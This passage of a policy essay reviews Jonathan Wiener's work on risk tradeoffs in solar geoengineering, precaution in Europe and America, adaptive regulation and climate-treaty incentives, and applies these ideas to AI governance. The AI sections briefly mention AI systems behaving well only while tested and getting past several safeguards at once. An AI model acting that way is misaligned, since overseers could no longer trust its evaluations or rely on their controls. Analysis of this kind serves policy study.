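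Felgenhauer and colleagues quote a comparison by the physicist David Keith, in which countries cut emissions nearly to zero after mid-century and the extra heating from greenhouse gases peaks in 2075 at 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Reflecting sunlight could lower that peak to 3 watts. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, so this would mean reflecting only about 0.4% of the sunlight it now absorbs. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.5 watts. If that eventually warms the planet by 3°C, a common estimate, removing one watt would eventually avoid nearly 0.9°C of warming.

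Reflecting one watt of sunlight would reduce warming, the target risk, but Felgenhauer and colleagues weigh that benefit against possible damage to the ozone layer, acid rain in pristine regions, shifts in rainfall and international conflict. Another risk is "termination shock". The particles last only one or two years, so if a war or political crisis stopped the flights, the planet would soon absorb that watt again and warm much faster than it otherwise would have. Reflecting 3 watts would make the shock far worse. Felgenhauer and colleagues think the lowest total risk might come from a low-to-intermediate amount of reflection, enough to lower peak warming while emissions cuts and carbon removal take effect. This seems plausible if the last degree of warming does the most damage, because a small amount of reflection would then prevent the worst of it.

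The precautionary principle alone can't settle whether to deploy the particles, because it supports both deploying them as a precaution against climate change and banning them as a risky new technology. Felgenhauer and colleagues call this "dueling precautions" and propose instead comparing the whole set of risks with and without reflection.

Nobody could learn very quickly by trying it, either. Felgenhauer and colleagues note that scientists might need two or three decades to tell how much of a change in global temperature was due to the particles. A government could find chemical traces in the stratosphere much sooner, but it couldn't tell from them whether the policy was working. By the time it knew, stopping suddenly might be dangerous.

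A different technology would change the tradeoffs but not eliminate them. Wiener and colleagues consider a giant sunshade in space, nearly a million miles from Earth, which would avoid acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. But countries might race to occupy the best orbit or fight over who controls the temperature. They might be less likely to abandon such an expensive and prestigious project, but replacing it would take longer if it failed.

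Critics have objected that this sort of analysis favours reflecting sunlight, because comparing it only with a hotter planet can make it look unavoidable and because modellers can quantify rainfall much more easily than war. The second objection has some merit, since the 2022 analysis spends about twelve pages on physical effects and about two on conflict, weaker emissions cuts, termination and ethics. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener reply in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (2026) that a proper analysis also compares deeper emissions cuts, carbon removal and adaptation, and takes account of risks that nobody can quantify. They add that refusing to study the technology won't stop some government from using it.

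Their reply is convincing about what a good analysis should include, and the 2025 paper gives conflict and governance much more attention. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a war over the Earth's temperature. If that chance is large enough to decide the matter, careful modelling of everything else won't help much, because the result will depend on a guess about politics.

### Whether Europe is more cautious than America

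Wiener has also studied how much precaution governments take in practice. In the 2000s many people believed that Europe had embraced the precautionary principle while the United States waited for proof. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argued that American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than Europe's from the 1960s until about 1990, after which Europe's were generally stricter. He attributed this shift to public pressure, changes in political leaders' views and different rules about how much evidence officials needed before acting. Genetically modified food, hormones in beef and climate change all fit his account fairly well.

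These disputes are also famous, so they may not be typical. James Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a 2005 study. They compiled a list of nearly 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference in average strictness across all the risks. They found a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, but the most common pattern for an individual risk was no change in which side was stricter.

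*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener edited with Hammitt and two others, combined this quantitative work with case studies. The editors concluded that Europe and the United States are both selective about precaution. Europe took more precautions against hormones in beef, for example, and the United States against terrorism. Wiener co-wrote the chapters on both topics. American precaution could be drastic and have countervailing risks. In 2005 Wiener had suggested that military intervention in Iraq might help terrorists find recruits and might create enough chaos for someone to steal biological weapons.

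Random selection keeps researchers from picking cases that suit a theory, but a simple average gives an obscure hazard as much weight as climate change, and a count of which side is stricter doesn't show how much stricter it is. Vogel could fairly say that a reversal on a few very important risks matters more than stability on dozens of minor ones. The two accounts are compatible if Europe became the stricter side mainly in the prominent disputes, which would also produce the modest average shift that Hammitt and colleagues found.

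For uncommons risks, both comparisons have the same weakness. They measure the two sides against each other, so a tie could mean that both sides are suitably careful or that both are neglecting the same catastrophe.

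## How law can act before a first disaster, from climate treaties to AI

Governments often write their strictest rules just after a disaster, which is too late for a disaster that nobody survives. Wiener has worked on two ways to act sooner: domestic rules that officials revise as evidence arrives, and treaties that give reluctant countries a reason to join. He developed both mainly for pollution and climate change, and has recently begun to apply such ideas to AI.

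### When disasters lead to rules

Wiener edited *Policy Shock* (2017) with his Duke colleagues Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and Kimberly Krawiec. Its ten case studies cover crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some governments responded by tightening standards or reorganising their agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that hid how little they were doing.

In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), the editors question the common belief that crises produce regulation. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant change in the rules, while Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a prior crisis. The editors wanted to know how crises change regulation, so they chose cases in which new rules followed. This means the book can't show how often crises lead to new rules.

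The acid rain law is encouraging, but it's a weak precedent for uncommons risks because acid rain was more like a commons problem. It had been damaging lakes for years, so scientists could measure the harm and voters could see it.

The editors also suggest that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate crises and recommend reforms. The US National Transportation Safety Board already does this for plane crashes. A similar body for uncommons risks would have to study smaller accidents and near misses, because it couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

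### Planning to change the rules

Adaptive regulation means designing rules so that officials will review and revise them as evidence arrives. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) count a rule as adaptive only if the government commits in advance to reconsidering it from scratch and organises research to inform that review. They examined 32 American initiatives that seemed to involve such reviews and found only five that met both conditions. Some agencies had changed their rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency had published studies of how well its past rules worked, but its staff didn't know of any case in which the studies had led to a revision.

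The best example McCray and colleagues found was the regulation of particulate matter, which is soot and other fine particles in the air. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. For each review, the agency's scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, outside experts check the summary, and officials decide whether to change the standard. Congress also paid for extra research on particles, which the agency scheduled to be ready for its coming reviews.

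The agency first limited the total amount of particles in the air because the early worry was about visible black smoke. Later studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the agency switched to a limit on particles under 10 micrometres across, then added one for particles under 2.5 micrometres. It had learned that it was measuring the wrong thing, which is more useful than learning that a limit is slightly too loose. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal regulation, and that particle controls produced about 90% of those, or roughly two-thirds of the total.

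Even this programme ran late. The agency repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after outsiders sued.

Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, found slow progress. In a report that year for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, they examined how to make the reviews regular. According to their summary of the report, *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), at least 40 statutes require repeated reviews, but agencies carry them out inconsistently. Agencies are more likely to do a review if the law sets an interval, such as "every five years", than if it only requires review "periodically". Congress rarely explains in these laws why it chose the interval.

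Bennear and Wiener think reviews should be more frequent where knowledge or circumstances change quickly, and less frequent where reviews are more burdensome, for example because they take more staff time or leave businesses more uncertain about whether rules will change. They don't recommend periodic review for every rule.

Other obstacles came up at a 2016 conference that Wiener helped organise for the International Risk Governance Council. According to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the political scientist Kenneth Oye said that established companies often prefer the existing rules, under which they have succeeded, and fear that any revision will be stricter. Regulators don't like to reopen rules they fought hard to get. Granger Morgan, an engineer, gave an example of how outdated requirements can survive as a result. When manufacturers didn't understand metal casting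 well, regulators made them add extra metal to cast parts for safety. Manufacturers understand casting now, but the requirement is still there.

### What Rowell and Wiener propose for AI

Wiener's most developed proposals that cover AI are in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, which he wrote with Arden Rowell, a law professor at the University of Illinois. Wiener and Rowell argue that new technologies are often hard to regulate because regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, the outcomes may be extremely good or extremely bad, and people or the technology itself may react to the rules.

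Rowell and Wiener make adaptive regulation the default because it suits the first two features. Officials can begin with what they know and update the rules as they learn more. For extreme outcomes, they recommend that regulators specify which outcomes they mean and plan for them using scenarios. A detailed scenario partly remedies unavailability by giving officials something to picture, but it could also lead them to prepare only for that version of the disaster.

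AI differs from many older hazards, such as asteroids, because companies and AI systems may react to regulation. A company might move abroad or redesign a product to fall just outside a legal definition, and an AI system might behave well only while someone is testing it. Rowell and Wiener recommend pairing prevention with coping, which climate experts call mitigation and adaptation. Countries cut emissions to limit warming, for example, and build sea walls to cope with the warming they won't prevent. A government worried about AI-run cyberattacks could similarly restrict access to the most capable systems and repair the computer networks those systems might attack.

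Wiener's CV listed the project under an earlier title that ended "from Climate to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The published version refers to AI more broadly. *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), also by Wiener and Rowell, discusses the most extreme outcome and draws lessons from climate policy.

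### Learning before the first catastrophe

Making adaptive regulation the default for technologies that might cause an uncommons catastrophe poses a problem, because adaptive regulation depends on learning, but Wiener bases his case for precaution on the fact that we cannot learn from such events.

The pace of AI makes the difficulty worse. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold between annual reviews, though the danger doesn't necessarily grow as much. Over the five years that the Clean Air Act allows, the length would grow about 100,000-fold,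 though the trend may not last that long. A regulator could therefore finish a careful review of systems that developers had already replaced.

Reviewers may also wrongly conclude from a lack of disasters that precautions were unnecessary. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of five quiet years is 99.5%, so five quiet years are almost no evidence about whether the danger is real. This is a particular problem for sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. These clauses help clear away outdated rules like the one on cast metal, but they could also end protection against a rare catastrophe because it hadn't happened yet.

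These are good reasons to set some limits in advance. An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest proposes that legislators pass laws now that take effect automatically as AI reaches particular stages. A law might require outside testing once a system can complete a month-long software project, for instance, so that no new vote would be needed when companies have the most money at stake. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) also argues that policymakers should anticipate catastrophic AI risks, citing COVID-19 as an example of the harm that can result from overlooking catastrophic risks.

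Economists have found a related reason for caution even where learning is possible. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption. In their model, faster growth increases both the benefits lost by waiting and the possible damage, but a society that has waited can still adopt the technology later.

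The best argument against setting limits early is that lawmakers may choose the wrong ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the idea that fast technological change requires fast lawmaking and warns that law can threaten the future too. The history of particulate matter regulation gives this worry some support, because regulators spent years limiting the total amount of particles when the small ones mattered most. A limit on AI task length could be the same kind of mistake if some other ability turned out to be more dangerous.

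Regulators can also learn a good deal without a catastrophe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a laboratory runs 1,000 dangerous experiments a year behind three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. All three would fail together about once in a thousand years. But at least one would fail in about 30 experiments a year, and exactly two would fail together about once every three years. A regulator who collected reports of these failures could estimate the chance of a catastrophe long before one occurred and see which safeguard needed work. Aviation regulators have used this approach for decades, collecting pilots' confidential reports of near misses.

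This works only if investigators know which failures could lead to disaster and if those failures are independent. An AI system that can get past one safeguard might get past the other two for the same reason. In that case, all three would fail together far more often than once in a thousand years, and a record of single failures would be falsely reassuring. Scenarios can help people look for shared weaknesses, but they are only guesses about what could happen.

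So the two parts of Wiener's argument are compatible if regulators learn from something other than the catastrophe itself. They can learn about its causes from near misses, and about the side effects of a precaution by trying it. But adaptive regulation doesn't determine how strict a rule should be at first. For most products, a government can start with a loose rule and tighten it after some people get hurt. For an uncommons risk, it seems better to start with a strict rule and loosen it when there is positive evidence of safety, not merely because time has passed. That approach would also fit Winter and Bullock's argument in *Radical Optionality* that governments should preserve as many options as they can before transformative AI arrives. However, a strict rule could delay useful medicines or defences against other catastrophes.

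### Paying countries to join a treaty

A country that regulates carefully may still suffer from a catastrophe that begins elsewhere. It can't force its rules on other countries, because a treaty generally binds only those that consent to it. Wiener wrote about the politics of this kind of regulation in *On the Political Economy of Global Environmental Regulation* (1999). He then developed a detailed climate plan with Richard Stewart, who had been his boss at the Justice Department during the climate convention talks.

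In *Reconstructing Climate Policy* (2003), Stewart and Wiener criticised the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement for industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels. The protocol set no limits for developing countries, and the United States refused to ratify it, so it left out more than half of the world's emissions.

Partial coverage causes another problem, called leakage. When some countries limit emissions, polluting industries tend to grow in the countries that don't. Stewart and Wiener cite studies suggesting that this would cancel 5% to 30% of the cuts under limits like Kyoto's. Leakage also makes the treaty harder to expand, because the countries outside it come to depend more on polluting industries, so joining later would cost them more.

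Each country therefore has to expect to be better off inside the treaty than outside it. Stewart and Wiener doubted that China would expect this, since forecasts at the time suggested moderate warming might help its farmers. They concluded that China would have to be "paid to play", and that the best payment was extra emissions allowances.

Suppose two countries, one rich and one poor, each emit 100 million tons a year. The rich country wants to reduce the total by 20 million tons. The poor country gains nothing from a cooler climate. Cutting a ton costs $50 in the rich country and $10 in the poor one. A treaty gives the rich country allowances for 70 million tons and the poor country allowances for 110 million, 10 million more than it needs. The poor country cuts its emissions by 20 million tons, at a cost of $200 million, and sells its 30 million spare allowances to the rich country for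 $30 each. It receives $900 million, for a net gain of $700 million. The rich country pays $900 million instead of the $1 billion it would have spent to make the same cut at home.

Stewart and Wiener call the extra allowances "headroom". Environmentalists could object that headroom rewards a polluter, but Stewart and Wiener reply that Kyoto did not limit developing countries' emissions, while their plan would at least cap them. They prefer allowances to foreign aid partly because a country that sells allowances has to keep its own emissions down.

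They also proposed that the United States and China join at the same time, because neither was likely to join without the other. Existing members also had a reason to prefer this, since the United States, as a large buyer of allowances, would drive up the price if it joined alone, while China, as a large seller, would push it down. In *Climate Change Policy and Policy Change in China* (2008), Wiener still favoured appealing to China's national interest, when others were recommending an appeal to moral duty.

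The plan uses allowance trading to win countries' consent, but this is less useful if they can't agree on how trading should work. *Choosing Environmental Instruments in a Transnational Context* (1999) points out that trading between countries requires detailed international rules, which generally need unanimous consent too. Stewart and Wiener's own history of Kyoto supports this. Negotiators authorised trading in two short sentences, and the later fight over the details helped to deadlock the talks in The Hague in 2000.

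Later events supported the political half of the plan more than the economic half. The United States and China formally joined the Paris climate agreement on the same day in September 2016. But that agreement lets each country choose its own target, so it provides no evidence on whether headroom allowances could persuade a reluctant country to join. The United States has since left the agreement twice, which shows that a treaty has to remain worthwhile for countries after they join.

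### What carries over to AI

Stewart and Wiener designed their plan for greenhouse gases, and much of it depends on being able to count emissions. Governments can convert each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and a ton does the same harm wherever it comes from. Wiener notes in *Policy Design for International Greenhouse Gas Control* that a formal trading system could not work without a cap on total emissions.

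Countries have not agreed on such a quantity for AI. Computing power may be the easiest to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount, so a fixed limit would allow systems to become more dangerous each year.

A better unit might not solve the problem either. Warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's failure. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, other countries' caution couldn't make up for one country's carelessness. A country that bought the right to build such a system would only move the danger. Leakage would be more serious for the same reason. A climate treaty that loses 30% of its effect to leakage still delivers the other 70%, but an AI treaty might lose nearly all of its value if one dangerous project moved abroad.

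An AI treaty would also need to make joining worthwhile. Instead of emissions allowances, members could offer one another, but not countries that stayed out, advanced computer chips, safety tools or warnings about newly discovered dangers. Stewart and Wiener's argument that the United States and China should join a climate treaty together may apply even more strongly to AI, because each has reason to fear that the other would gain an advantage by staying out.

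The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, shows how far governments are from such a treaty. France and Canada signed, but the United States and China did not. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing therefore requires little of a country, and a country that refuses does not lose much either.

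The list of countries somewhat understates the Call's coverage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so it includes some leading American developers even though their government stayed out. Google and Meta didn't sign. Companies can drop a commitment more easily than countries can leave a treaty, especially if a competitor that made no promises starts to pull ahead.

The incident alerts could be the most useful part if the signers share near misses as well as actual harm, since regulators could learn from them before a catastrophe. Limiting the alerts to members could also give countries a reason to join. But withholding a warning from outsiders would be dangerous when an accident in one country could harm everyone, so it may be better to share the alerts with all countries.

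Stewart and Wiener warned in 2003 that a badly designed climate institution would be far worse than a few years' delay in cutting emissions, because countries would find it so hard to fix. That advice was reasonable for a gas that builds up over decades, but it is harder to follow for AI, where a few years might be most of the time available to act. Adopting a modest agreement that members have promised to revisit might be safer than waiting for a well-designed one, if they keep that promise.
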